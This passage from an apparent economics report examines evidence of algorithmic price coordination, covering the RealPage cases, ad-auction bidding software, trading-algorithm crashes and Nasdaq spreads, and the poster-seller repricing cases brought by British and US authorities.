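Tenants began suing RealPage and its customers in October 2022. The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords in January 2025. It also had a criminal investigation, which it closed in December 2024, according to a RealPage statement reported by Inman (2024). In August 2025 Greystar, the largest US apartment manager, agreed to a proposed settlement.

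RealPage followed with a settlement on 24 November 2025. Under the terms the Justice Department announced, RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' private data to calculate rents. The company may still train its models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old, but the models may not distinguish between areas smaller than a state. It must also stop its market surveys, accept a court-appointed monitor, and remove or redesign features that limit rent cuts. RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. A federal court has also given preliminary approval to 26 settlements with renters.

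Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), a law firm's review published in November, reports that another large landlord reached a proposed settlement with the Justice Department in the third quarter. A federal court also allowed a group of state attorneys general to pursue their claims against RealPage and three landlords, and the District of Columbia secured more settlements in its own case. These settlements do not establish whether the software raised rents.

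Canada's Competition Bureau, by contrast, closed its inquiry on 10 November 2025 because too few landlords used the software for it to harm competition substantially. The Bureau had opened the inquiry in January 2025 because of public concern about housing costs, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. The Competition Bureau (2025) added that use had fallen significantly since late 2024, after the public scrutiny began, but it remains concerned about the software's possible effects. The decision is consistent with the US estimates, in which the gain from coordination depends on how many nearby competitors use the same program.

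### What local bans could reveal

San Francisco's ban on rent-setting software that uses competitors' private data took effect in October 2024. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026) lists 13 more local laws, including those in Philadelphia, Seattle and Minneapolis. The last, in Rockville, Maryland, takes effect in January 2027. New York has also restricted such software, and RealPage is challenging that law on constitutional grounds. In July and August 2026, tenants in San Francisco, San Diego, Seattle and Philadelphia sued landlords under the new local laws.

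Because the laws took effect at different times, researchers could compare the change in rents after each ban with the change in similar cities that had none. If coordination had been raising rents, a ban should lower them relative to those cities, especially where many neighbouring buildings used the same software. Occupancy should also rise. Both changes together would be more convincing than a fall in rents alone, which might only mean that demand had weakened.

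Several vendors responded to lawsuits and new laws by ending or restricting their use of competitors' private data. Landlords in cities without a ban may therefore have lost the same features at about the same time as those in cities with one, which makes the two groups harder to compare. A study would need the date each building's software changed, because using the date of the local law instead could hide a real effect. Most of the laws also target the use of private data, so landlords could keep using a shared program that relies on public rents. If rents stayed high after landlords switched to such a program, that would suggest pooled data had not been keeping them up.

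## Advertising auctions: bidding software and the price of ads

Advertisers use software to decide what they will pay for ads, whereas landlords and online sellers use it to set the prices they charge. If advertisers' programs coordinate, ads become cheaper, and the search engine, website or marketplace that sells them loses revenue.

These platforms hold a separate auction each time somebody searches for a keyword or opens a page. Search engines usually charge for each click on an ad, while sellers of display ads, such as banners on a news site, charge each time the ad appears. There are too many bids to place by hand, so they are placed by software, which may belong to the advertiser, an agency or the platform.

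### What coordination looks like when the software is buying

Suppose two shoe shops bid for a single ad slot, and a click is worth $8 to shop A and $6 to shop B. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Each shop should bid what a click is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. Shop A would gain nothing by bidding $8, so it tries to bid just enough to beat B. Bidding below the true value is called shading.

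| | A's bid | B's bid | Price A pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, competing | $8.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| First-price, competing | $6.01 | $6.00 | $6.01 |
| Second-price, coordinating | $8.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| First-price, coordinating | $1.01 | $1.00 | $1.01 |

Under first-price rules, B could win a click worth $6 to it by bidding $1.02, so the arrangement lasts only if something deters B from doing so. Under second-price rules, B could win only by bidding above A's $8 bid, and it would then pay $8 for the same $6 click. But B has no reason to bid low either, because its low bid saves money only for A.

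That may be why learning programs behave differently under the two rules. Zhao and Berman cite simulations by Banchio and Skrzypacz, among others, in which such programs settle on low bids in first-price auctions but not in ordinary second-price ones. To show that this happens in a real market, researchers would need evidence that bidders kept passing up profitable higher bids, as B does when it bids $1. Low prices alone would not show this, because bidders normally shade their bids and outsiders rarely know what a click is worth to an advertiser.

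### Bidding robots in 2002

*Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) gives the most direct view of bidding programs at work. Its data cover every bid in 1,000 top keyword markets at Overture, a search-advertising company that Yahoo bought in 2003, for the year from June 2002. Overture generally ran first-price auctions and offered advertisers a bidding robot. The advertiser set a maximum price per click, and the robot raised the bid a cent at a time to reach the best position available within that limit. It lowered the bid whenever it could keep the same position for less.

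In Edelman and Ostrovsky's example, a click is worth 60 cents to one advertiser and 80 cents to a second, and the minimum bid is 5 cents. The two outbid each other by a cent at a time until the second bids 61 cents. The first would lose money by bidding higher, so it drops to 5 cents, which still buys the position below. The second now needs only 6 cents to stay on top, so it drops too, and the climb starts again. Edelman and Ostrovsky found this sawtooth pattern for most keywords, most of the time. The bids climb slowly and fall suddenly, the reverse of the price cycle on Amazon.

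Overture's robot followed a fixed rule and did not learn. An advertiser that drops its bid has already lost the top position and is just cutting its own bill, whereas an Amazon seller who resets a price is trying to get its rival to follow. The bidding cycle can still make ads much cheaper. If bids stay at each step between 5 and 60 cents for an equal time, they average 32.5 cents, whereas a second-price auction would bring in 60 cents.

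How much the cycles cost Overture in practice is less clear. Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated what it would have earned from a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which extends the second-price rule to several slots by charging each advertiser for the value the others lose because of its presence. They assumed that each advertiser valued a click at its highest bid of the week. They estimated that this auction would have earned 7 to 9 percent more on popular keywords, which had an average of at least ten bidders, but 24 to 34 percent less on average across all keywords.

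The researchers consider the popular keywords more relevant because valuable keywords were attracting more bidders over time. They also point out that an advertiser's highest bid may understate what a click is worth to it, which would make the alternative look worse than it is. But the comparison both removes the cycles and changes the auction rules, so it cannot show how much revenue the robots alone cost Overture.

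By 2005 Google and Yahoo had both moved to rules based on the second price. Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top ad for ten keywords about every seven minutes for 12 days, and the median ad stayed on top for 14 minutes. For "arthritis" on Google, one site always regained the top position within minutes of losing it, while its rival sometimes took more than 14 hours. They suspected a fast robot was competing with a slow one or with a person. The records are evidence of quick reactions, but the researchers could not see the bids and so could not tell whether prices were low.

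### Competing advertisers with the same agency

Advertisers have since handed much of their bidding to agencies. Decarolis and Rovigatti (2019), in *From Mad Men to Maths Men*, studied nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions from 2014 to 2017, involving about 6,000 of the largest US online advertisers. Intermediaries were involved in about 75 percent of the ad slots sold. Most of the agencies belonged to one of seven networks, including WPP and Omnicom, which used automated systems at central desks to bid.

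Decarolis and Rovigatti illustrate the problem with three advertisers who bid 4, 3 and 1 for one slot under second-price rules. If each has its own agency, the highest bidder wins and pays 3. If the top two share an agency, it can withhold the bid of 3 or reduce it to 1 or less, so that the highest bidder still wins but pays 1.

When advertisers join an agency, their average price per click falls from about $4 to $3, but this may be because they were bidding too much before. The researchers therefore studied the 21 cases in their data in which a network bought an agency, since the agency's bidding was presumably already competent. The agency with the widest reach, SHIFT Communications, had clients in 1,049 markets, so the price of ads in any one of them is unlikely to have caused its purchase.

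They grouped keywords into roughly 26,000 markets by meaning and by which advertisers bid on them. For each market they calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of the intermediaries. If two agencies with 10 and 12 percent of a market's clicks merge, the index rises by 2 × 10 × 12 = 240 points. In markets affected by an acquisition, the index rose by an average of 245 points. The researchers used the part of this rise that followed mechanically from the acquisitions as their instrument.

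A rise of 245 points lowered Google's revenue in a market by about 11 percent (95 percent confidence interval of about 5.5 to 17 percent). Averaging the rise by acquisition instead of by market gives 120 points and a revenue loss of 5.5 percent. The estimate covers only the short run and leaves out Google's response, which included higher minimum bids from May 2017 and fewer ad slots.

Decarolis and Rovigatti attribute the loss to cheaper clicks, but their estimate for the price per click implies a fall of only about 3 percent for the same 245 points. Their estimates for the number of searches and keywords are also negative, but too imprecise to show an effect. The fall in prices is therefore fairly well supported, but the 11 percent loss probably includes something besides cheaper clicks. The result also depends on how they define a market. When they used the advertisers' 23 industries instead,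 the sign of the effect reversed and its size became implausible. The narrower markets make more sense, because each industry includes many advertisers who never compete for the same keyword, but nobody can check them against a list of true markets.

Agencies have several ways to lower the price of ads. After agency acquisitions, advertisers became less likely to bid on their rivals' brand names. An agency can also show two clients' ads in different postcodes or at different times of day, so that the two never compete in the same auction. Strategies differed a lot between networks. When MDC bought the agency Forsman, the two firms' clients stopped overlapping on most of the keywords they had shared, but when WPP bought SHIFT Communications, most of the overlap remained. Industry experts also told the researchers that pooled data can improve the quality scores Google gives to ads, which lowers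 the price per click without any coordination of bids.

This is coordination through a common supplier, as with landlords who share pricing software, and it does not require independent programs to learn to coordinate. The advertisers may not have intended it. Decarolis and Rovigatti consider it legal in the US and the EU as long as the agency decides on its own how to bid and the advertisers did not hire the agency to fix prices.

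### What happened when display auctions changed their rules

Bidding programs that learn independently had a better opportunity to coordinate when most display-ad exchanges moved from second-price to first-price auctions. Programs that had been bidding their full value now had to learn how far below that value to bid. If they had behaved like the programs in the simulations, prices should have ended up lower than under the old rules.

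*Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021) compared websites on one exchange that switched auction formats at different times. The May 2026 revision reports that the price of an ad jumped by 25 to 75 percent after a switch. For the later switches, the increase tended to fade, although how much depends on the statistical method. The researchers think that bidders didn't lower their bids enough at first and then learned to lower them more. In theory, this ordinary learning by each bidder on its own should bring prices back to about their old level, because the two formats bring in the same revenue on average under standard assumptions.

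Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023), in *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, tested this explanation with individual bids from a platform that switched in early 2019. They compared a large US website with foreign sites of the same publisher that switched later. Revenue on the US site rose for about four weeks and returned to normal after five, much as Goke and colleagues had found.

Individual bids, by contrast, fell by only about 5 percent on average. Alcobendas and Zeithammer measured this by tracking bids by the same bidder for the same ad in the same place. The bidders were demand-side platforms, companies whose software bids on behalf of many advertisers.

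To judge whether 5 percent was enough, the researchers calculated how valuable an ad would have to be for the new bid to make sense. Suppose a bidder used to bid $6 under second-price rules, which implies that the ad is worth $6 to it. It now bids $5.70 and keeps 30 cents each time it wins. A bid of $5 would keep $1 per win, so if it won 80 percent as often, the bidder would earn 80 cents for every 30 cents it earns now. Bidding $5.70 makes sense only if the ad is worth at least $8.50. In the real data, the average ad would have had to become at least 30 percent more valuable overnight to justify the new bids.

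About three quarters of the ads studied still had bids that were too high three months after the switch, with no sign of a downward trend. The return to normal revenue must therefore have had some other cause, such as better bidding on new ads or by other bidders. The sample is small and covers only ads that ran for months, which bidders may have neglected. Still, coordination would have made these programs bid too low, not too high.

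Neither study reports that first-price rules left revenue lower than before, so there was no loss to attribute to learning bidders. But three months may be too short for coordination to develop, and an average price can hide differences between auctions. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner note in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* that the two formats earn more similar amounts as the number of bidders grows, but that targeting and private deals may leave few real competitors for a particular ad. Auctions with few competitors would be the best place to look for coordination. Alcobendas and Zeithammer's method could be adapted to test for bids that are too low, given what each bidder would gain by raising its own.

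### Cheaper ads and cheaper products

Coordination on bids could even help shoppers on Amazon if, as Zhao and Berman argue, sellers pass on part of what they save on advertising. Suppose shoppers look only at the first product on the page, so its seller faces no competition once it has won that position. At a price of p dollars, the seller sells 20 − p units, each of which costs $10 to supply and $4 to advertise, and its most profitable price is $17. If sellers stop bidding against each other and the advertising cost falls to zero, the most profitable price falls to $15, so buyers get half of the $4 saving.

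When shoppers look at only one product, sellers barely compete on price, so they have little to gain from coordinating on higher prices.

Zhao and Berman's evidence that programs learn to coordinate comes entirely from simulations. Two Q-learning programs each chose from 15 prices and 10 bids, without seeing the other's bid. When all shoppers looked at every product, the programs charged more than the competitive price, as in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues. As more shoppers looked only at the sponsored product, competing sellers would have bid more for that position and raised their prices to cover the cost. The programs bid less than competing sellers would have, and once enough shoppers looked only at the sponsored product, their prices were also below the competitive level. The simulation used first-price auctions for simplicity, although Amazon charges each advertiser according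 to the next-highest bid. Zhao and Berman expect this to make little difference because bidders in Amazon's kind of auction also have reason to bid less than the position is worth to them.

The real Amazon data cover prices, and the regression does not test whether bids were lower where more sellers used algorithms. The lower bids come from the simulation, although Knowledge at Wharton describes them as if sellers on Amazon had made them.

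In markets where shoppers looked at few products, prices were about $25 lower when algorithm use was high, controlling for product category. Where shoppers looked at many products, prices were an estimated $1.80 higher, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data therefore give some support to the claim that algorithms lowered prices where shoppers looked at few products, but almost none to the claim that they raised prices elsewhere.

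The $25 also looks too large for the explanation. The average suggested bid in the data was $1.39 a click. For savings on ads to account for the $25, sellers would have to have been paying for about 18 clicks per sale, then stopped paying for clicks altogether and passed on all of the savings. Clicks may cost more in these markets, but the products there were also much more expensive to begin with, so the two groups of markets probably differ in ways that the product categories do not capture.

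### When the auctioneer supplies the software

Overture sold the clicks that its own robot bid for. Google is in a similar position because it offers advertisers "smart bidding", a set of automated bidding options. An auctioneer's own bidding software could have an advantage when auction rules change, since the auctioneer can adapt it before the new rules take effect.

When many competitors use the auctioneer's bidding software, they share a supplier, as they do when they hire the same agency. But an agency wants its clients to pay less, whereas a search engine earns more when advertisers pay more, so it would have little reason to keep a program that had learned to hold bids down. The greater danger for advertisers may be a program that bids too high, which they could find hard to notice because they don't see the other bids. Decarolis and Rovigatti suggest that some advertisers may hesitate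 to trust Google to bid for them in its own auctions. Decarolis told the American Economic Association that platforms could use such tools to bypass agencies and protect their own monopoly power, and he urged regulators to watch for this.

A marketplace such as Amazon earns money from both ads and sales commissions. In Zhao and Berman's simulations, lower ad bids could raise its total income by making products cheaper and increasing sales. Raising the minimum bid did not help, because once it exceeded the programs' earlier bids, they learned to bid below it and the marketplace lost still more advertising revenue. Raising the commission worked better. A marketplace might therefore be willing to supply software that keeps bids low, but Berman warns that regulators could then accuse it of helping sellers to collude.

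Sellers on Amazon can also buy such software from other companies. In October 2025, Zhao and Berman listed two, Feedvisor and Profasee, that advertised tools for setting prices and managing ads together. If bids fell after sellers adopted these tools, researchers would need to know which vendor each seller used before attributing the fall to independent learning. They would also need the bids, which Amazon keeps private.

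## Trading algorithms: crashes, crowding and dealer spreads

On a financial exchange, the same program may buy and sell within a second. Many of these programs belong to market makers, firms that offer to buy from any seller and sell to any buyer. A market maker might buy a share at $19.95 and sell it at $20.05. The ten-cent difference is the spread, which has to cover the firm's costs and the risk that the price moves while it holds the share.

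Competition should narrow the spread, because the next order normally goes to whoever offers the best price. Suppose a five-cent spread would cover market makers' costs, but they all keep it at ten cents because each expects the others to match a narrower one. They would then be doing the same as the two sellers who stayed at 20.

Trading algorithms are better known for crashes, in which many programs sell at once. This can also look like coordination, but the programs drive down the price they all receive and usually do worse than if they had waited. A wide spread, by contrast, earns market makers money for as long as it lasts.

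### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in history reported record losses. The funds used statistical models to buy shares that looked cheap and bet against shares that looked expensive, a strategy meant to protect them from market-wide swings.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, describe heavy losses at quantitative funds on Tuesday 7 and Wednesday 8 August, when the overall market moved relatively little. The losses continued on Thursday. On Friday much of the price movement that had hurt the funds reversed, but many had already cut their positions and missed part of the recovery. Press reports put month-to-date losses at 5 to 30 percent.

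Khandani and Lo think that at least one large fund had to sell its holdings quickly, perhaps because its lenders demanded cash after losses on mortgage investments. The sale moved prices against every fund with similar holdings, and funds that had borrowed heavily could be forced to sell too. For example, a fund might own $100 million of shares, bought with $20 million of its own money and $80 million of borrowed money, and its lender might let it hold up to five times its own money. If another fund's selling lowers the price by 4 percent, the first fund has $96 million of shares and only $16 million of its own money. It must sell $16 million of shares to get back to the limit, which lowers the price for the next fund.

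In a second paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of about 805 million trades to date the selling more closely. They found signs that it began gradually in July, followed by a burst on the morning of 1 August and a longer one from the market's opening until 1 pm on 6 August. They also simulated a simple market-making rule that buys shares that have just fallen and sells shares that have just risen. The rule made money before and after that week but lost money during it, so they suspect that market makers began withdrawing on 8 August, leaving the funds with fewer buyers.

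This reconstruction is plausible but indirect, because the researchers could not see any fund's holdings, and they call their own hypotheses speculative. They attribute the losses more to overlapping portfolios than to a fault in any particular algorithm. Lenders' demands and the funds' own risk limits are enough to explain why so many funds sold together, even if no program had learned from another.

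### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Markets were already nervous about Greece's finances, and the Dow Jones index was down about 1.5 percent by 2 pm, according to testimony by the SEC, the US securities regulator. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the official report, gives most of the sequence:

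| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell very quickly, are among the first buyers and build up about 3,300 contracts. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts. The E-mini falls by about 3 percent. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, many with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The E-mini falls another 1.7 percent. |
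| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices then start to recover. |
| 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling. |

Waiting buy orders for the E-mini had shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to $58 million just before the pause. In individual shares and funds, many firms' systems shut down automatically, and some trades went through at a penny or at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60 percent away from earlier levels.

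The fund's program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, it would sell about 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then passed contracts back and forth until volume reached 30,000, it would sell 2,700, even though no new buyers had arrived. As with the two booksellers' multipliers, the absurd results came from the interaction of rules that were harmless on their own.

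*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses confidential records that identify the account behind every trade. It classifies 16 accounts as high-frequency traders based on their behaviour in the three days before the crash. Over those days and during the crash, their combined position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, long or short, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The second-by-second relationship between their holdings and the price did not change when prices fell.

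That result suggests that the programs kept doing what they had done all week until the market could no longer function normally. It doesn't rule out learning, since programs that had learned their behaviour earlier would have produced the same result. But there is no sign that the high-frequency traders had learned to act together, and the regulators' account doesn't depend on their having done so.

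The role of the fund's sale is less settled. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Nanex, a data vendor, argues the fund never sent orders designed to trade immediately at the buyers' prices. That would make the sale a less obvious trigger. They also cite a study by Menkveld and Yueshen that found half of the fund's orders were market orders, which do trade immediately.

### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

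On 15 October 2014, the price of US government bonds rose sharply and fell back within 12 minutes, without any apparent news. Staff from five US agencies investigated, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2015) published their findings in *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014*.

Slightly weak retail sales figures had come out at 8:30 am that day. The yield on ten-year bonds, which falls when their price rises, dropped by 0.11 percentage points in 25 minutes, although past reactions to such figures implied a drop of about 0.02. Over the next hour, traders left fewer and fewer orders waiting in the market. The yield then fell from 2.02 to 1.86 percent between 9:33 and 9:39, and was back at 1.99 by 9:45.

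Principal trading firms, which trade for themselves and almost entirely by program, accounted for 73.5 percent of trading in ten-year bonds while the price was rising. Some of their programs kept offering to buy and sell, as market makers do, while others bought aggressively as the price rose and sold as it fell. The staff found that most of the aggressive purchases increased the firm's exposure, rather than offsetting what it had just sold as a market maker.

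Some programs traded with others at the same firm. Such trades made up 14.9 percent of the volume in ten-year bonds during the rise, compared with 5.6 percent on the staff's comparison days. This can happen when one program posts an offer to sell and another detects a rising price and accepts the offer. The staff took no position on whether any of these trades were unlawful. If they were accidental, some firms had not coordinated their own programs, let alone reached an understanding with competitors.

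The staff found no single cause. They saw no exceptionally large order that could explain the move, and no group of firms changed its overall position much during the 12 minutes. The records of orders and trades cannot show whether the aggressive programs had learned to follow price moves or were written to do so. Either way, programs can follow a rising price without any agreement among them.

### Correlated trades on ordinary days

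Crashes are a poor guide to how trading programs normally behave. In *Rise of the Machines*, Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2014) examined trades between the euro, the dollar and the yen from September 2003 to December 2007, using data that recorded whether a person or a computer was on each side.

One test of whether trading programs tend to act alike is how often they trade with each other. Suppose programs place half of all buy orders and half of all sell orders. If their decisions are unrelated, about a quarter of trades should have a program on both sides. If the programs all tend to buy at the same time, they have to buy from people, and the share falls below a quarter.

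Chaboud and colleagues found evidence that the programs' strategies were highly correlated, but this did not seem to make the market work worse, "at least not on average". Price changes had become harder to predict from the changes just before them, which usually indicates a more efficient market. The researchers attribute this mainly to programs that posted offers for others to accept.

The average is consistent with rare days on which similar programs do great damage. But correlation is weak evidence of coordination anyway, because two programs that use the same news as input will often place the same order even if neither takes the other into account. Zhao and Berman's test for algorithmic sellers on Amazon has the same weakness.

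### How Nasdaq dealers kept spreads wide

The clearest evidence of market makers keeping spreads wide comes from human dealers. In the early 1990s, dealers on the US stock exchange Nasdaq quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, so a dealer could buy a share at $20 and sell it at $20⅛, a spread of 12.5 cents. If dealers used only even eighths, such as $20 and $20¼, the spread would be at least 25 cents.

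Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that market makers almost never quoted odd eighths for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, including Apple. An investor who bought 1,000 shares of one of these 70 stocks and sold them again at unchanged quotes would have lost at least $250 to the spread, while odd-eighth quotes could have reduced the loss to $125.

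Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-8th Quotes*, found that on 27 May dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and average spreads fell by nearly 50 percent. Dealers in Apple did the same on the next trading day. Individual dealers' records show that nearly all dealers in Apple and Microsoft switched in unison.

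The cost of trading a share is unlikely to halve overnight, so costs alone can hardly explain the earlier spreads. Christie and Schultz (1999) studied more of these switches in *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks*, covering 67 shares whose dealers began using odd eighths and 58 whose dealers stopped. Dealers often switched within a day, and spreads changed dramatically when they did.

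Two papers offer explanations that don't involve collusion. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* attributes the pattern to preference trading, in which a broker sends customers' orders to a chosen dealer even if another dealer was the first to offer that price. A dealer who narrows the spread may then gain few extra orders. *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns* (Kandel and Marx, 1997) shows that competition doesn't always push the spread down to cost when prices can move only in fixed steps. For instance, if a trade costs the dealer 16 cents, a spread of 12.5 cents loses money, and the next possible spread is 25 cents.

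Both arguments help explain why spreads were wide, but they explain less convincingly why nearly every dealer in a share changed its habits on the same day, just after the newspapers had reported those habits.

The dealers could also punish anyone who undercut them, because Nasdaq displayed the name of the dealer behind each quote. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) argue that other dealers could harass the offender or refuse to trade with it. If so, dealers should be more willing to use the avoided prices when they can quote anonymously. The researchers found evidence consistent with this on electronic networks that hid dealers' names.

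### Have algorithmic market makers done the same?

No comparable finding appears to exist for algorithmic market makers. The limited evidence on their spreads comes mostly from studies of other questions and points towards competition. In the Treasury market, ten firms carried out 94 percent of all trading by principal trading firms on 15 October 2014. Coordination is feasible among so few firms, yet the staff described spreads in general as very low by historical standards. During that day's 12 minutes of turmoil, the principal trading firms offered smaller quantities but kept their spreads tight, while the banks, which relied more on manual trading, widened theirs.

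In Treasury futures, the average spread on calm days was about 1.05 times the smallest allowed price step, so coordination could have widened it very little. Market makers may still have earned more than a competitive return, because the minimum step itself may have exceeded their costs. A search for an algorithmic equivalent of Nasdaq dealers' avoidance of odd-eighth quotes would have to start with less actively traded shares or bonds, where the spread is several steps wide.

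Market makers also have a stronger reason to undercut on exchanges like the one for the E-mini than they did on Nasdaq. The order with the best price trades first, and the earliest goes first when prices are equal, so a firm that wants to get ahead of the queue must offer a better price. Traders cannot see who posted an order, so they can't easily single out an undercutter for punishment. They can still match its price, which may be enough to deter undercutting.

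High-frequency traders also seem to exploit market makers who react too slowly. Kirilenko and colleagues found that just before the E-mini's price rose, high-frequency traders bought a disproportionate share of the last contracts on offer at the old price. This is hard to reconcile with the programs generally refraining from competition. It could also widen spreads without any coordination, because market makers who expect such losses have to charge more on their other trades. A wide spread, like a high price in a shop, would therefore need scrutiny before being attributed to coordination.

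The objection that programs learn too slowly to collude is much weaker for trading algorithms. The high-frequency accounts in the E-mini each made nearly 10,000 trades a day. At one round per trade, they would need about four months to complete the 850,000 rounds that Calvano and colleagues' programs took to settle. They might not learn the same behaviour, though, because demand in the simulation never changed, while financial markets change all the time.

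### Traders who hold back

Much of the present concern comes from a simulation of speculators, who trade on information that others lack, rather than market makers. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023) let programs that learned by trial and error trade on private information about an asset's value. The programs came to earn more than traders would under competition, without any agreement or communication.

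They can do this by trading less. Suppose two speculators both know that a share priced at $10 is worth $13, and each share they buy raises the price they both pay by one cent. If they compete, each buys 100 shares, the price rises to $12, and each makes $100. If each buys only 75, the price stops at $11.50 and each makes $112.50. Either could make about $127 by buying 112 shares while the other stayed at 75, so both have to resist buying more, just as shops that keep prices high have to resist undercutting each other. Other investors are worse off because the price stays further from the share's true value.

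Dou and colleagues identify two ways in which trading programs come to behave as if they were colluding. In the first, the programs trade cautiously until a price move suggests that one of them has stopped doing so, and then they trade aggressively. This works only if other trading isn't too erratic, because random price moves would otherwise hide a defection or set off aggressive trading by mistake. The second is a flaw in learning, in which the programs discard strategies too readily after disappointing results. It recalls the dispute over whether Q-learning sellers collude or merely fail to learn how to compete.

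Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and the researchers say there was none. This is mostly a disagreement about the definition of collusion, since tacit collusion requires no agreement. The objection is stronger against the second mechanism, in which no program deters another from trading more.

Restraint of this kind would be harder to detect in a real market than wide spreads. Anyone can measure a spread, but to tell whether a speculator traded less than its information justified, researchers would have to know what its program had predicted. A test of spreads would need records that identify the account behind each trade, and regulators have already used such records to study the crashes of 2010 and 2014. Regulators could check whether the same few rivals respond quickly when a market maker narrows its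 spread, and whether spreads widen in the months after firms introduce learning programs. For the second check, firms would have to disclose when they introduced the programs.

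## What competition cases reveal about who did the coordinating

Researchers who study price or trading data can see what the algorithms did, but they usually have to guess what their owners intended. Competition authorities and courts can demand emails, software settings and testimony, so their files are the best evidence of intent, though they cover only conduct that somebody noticed and chose to pursue.

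### Two poster sellers and their settings

The most detailed file is *Case 50223* (2016), the published decision of Britain's competition regulator, the CMA. GB eye, a producer of licensed posters, supplied the online retailer Trod and from 2010 also competed with it on Amazon's UK site. Trod complained that GB eye was undercutting it. According to the decision, GB eye first stopped cutting its prices on some products, and its Monday orders fell from 416 to 231 in a week. It then wanted Trod to stop cutting prices too. By 24 March 2011 the two had agreed not to undercut each other on posters and frames unless a third seller was cheaper.

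Staff at GB eye began by changing prices by hand on about 30 products. This was too much work for the whole range, so after three weeks they switched to repricing software, which they had heard about from Trod. The two companies used different vendors:

- GB eye's program normally charged 25 pence less than the cheapest rival. An employee entered Trod's seller number under "rule 55", which made the program match Trod's price whenever Trod was the cheapest.
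- Trod's program adjusted prices every 15 minutes, normally to undercut rivals. Trod put GB eye on the program's "ignore list", which exempted it from undercutting.

If Trod charged £3.99 and nobody was cheaper, GB eye also charged £3.99. If a third seller charged £3.75, GB eye could go down to £3.50 without breaking the agreement. On the day GB eye's software went live, its employee told colleagues that the company now had the same price as Trod on 99 percent of listings.

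The agreement still needed a lot of human attention. In August 2012 Amazon changed its data feed so that GB eye's program could no longer tell which seller was which. Rule 55 stopped working, and the program went back to undercutting Trod. A month later Trod took GB eye off its ignore list and complained that prices were collapsing. GB eye's employee replied that he had no interest in upsetting the balance, because he knew Trod would retaliate. As a stopgap, he set the program to match any seller's lowest price, and GB eye lost sales to other sellers as a result. The programs had been following the agreement for more than a year by then, but only because they were set to, and they undercut each other again once a setting failed.

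The emails also describe a test much like the forced price cut in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues. Before GB eye had any software, it lowered its prices on about five products to match Trod's, to see whether Trod's program would still undercut it. The program did, and GB eye refused to raise any more prices until Trod had fixed the problem.

The emails show that GB eye did not decide on its own to undercut every seller except Trod. An outsider watching Amazon would have seen two sellers with equal prices, which is common where sellers use a matching rule. The exception for Trod was unusual, but GB eye could have made it alone, since Trod was a large customer it did not want to lose.

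The CMA learned of the agreement because GB eye reported it in July 2015 under the leniency policy, which can spare a confessing company a fine. The CMA's *Online sales of posters and frames* records that Trod paid a fine of £163,371, after a 20 percent discount for admitting the offence and cooperating. GB eye paid nothing. Trod's managing director agreed not to run a UK company for five years.

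### The American poster case

Three months before GB eye came forward, US prosecutors charged David Topkins, a director at a Californian poster seller. PYMNTS's *Justice Department Pursues First Case Of Online Price Fixing* identifies the seller as Art.com. The charge may well have prompted GB eye's confession.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2015), the formal charge, Topkins and people at other firms discussed the prices of certain posters sold on Amazon between September 2013 and January 2014. They agreed to raise and stabilise those prices, and to use specific pricing algorithms to coordinate the changes. Topkins wrote code that made his company's off-the-shelf repricing software follow the agreement. The sellers also exchanged price and sales figures to check that the algorithms were working. The charge does not describe the pricing rule, so it is unclear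 whether the programs matched each other's prices, as in Britain.

Topkins agreed to plead guilty and cooperate with the investigation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2015) puts the affected sales at $575,000 and recommends a fine of $20,000, the minimum under the sentencing guidelines. The charge doesn't explain how prosecutors learned of the conspiracy. PYMNTS reports that Topkins lost his job in January 2014, the month the charged conspiracy ended, so his employer may have discovered the conspiracy before prosecutors did.

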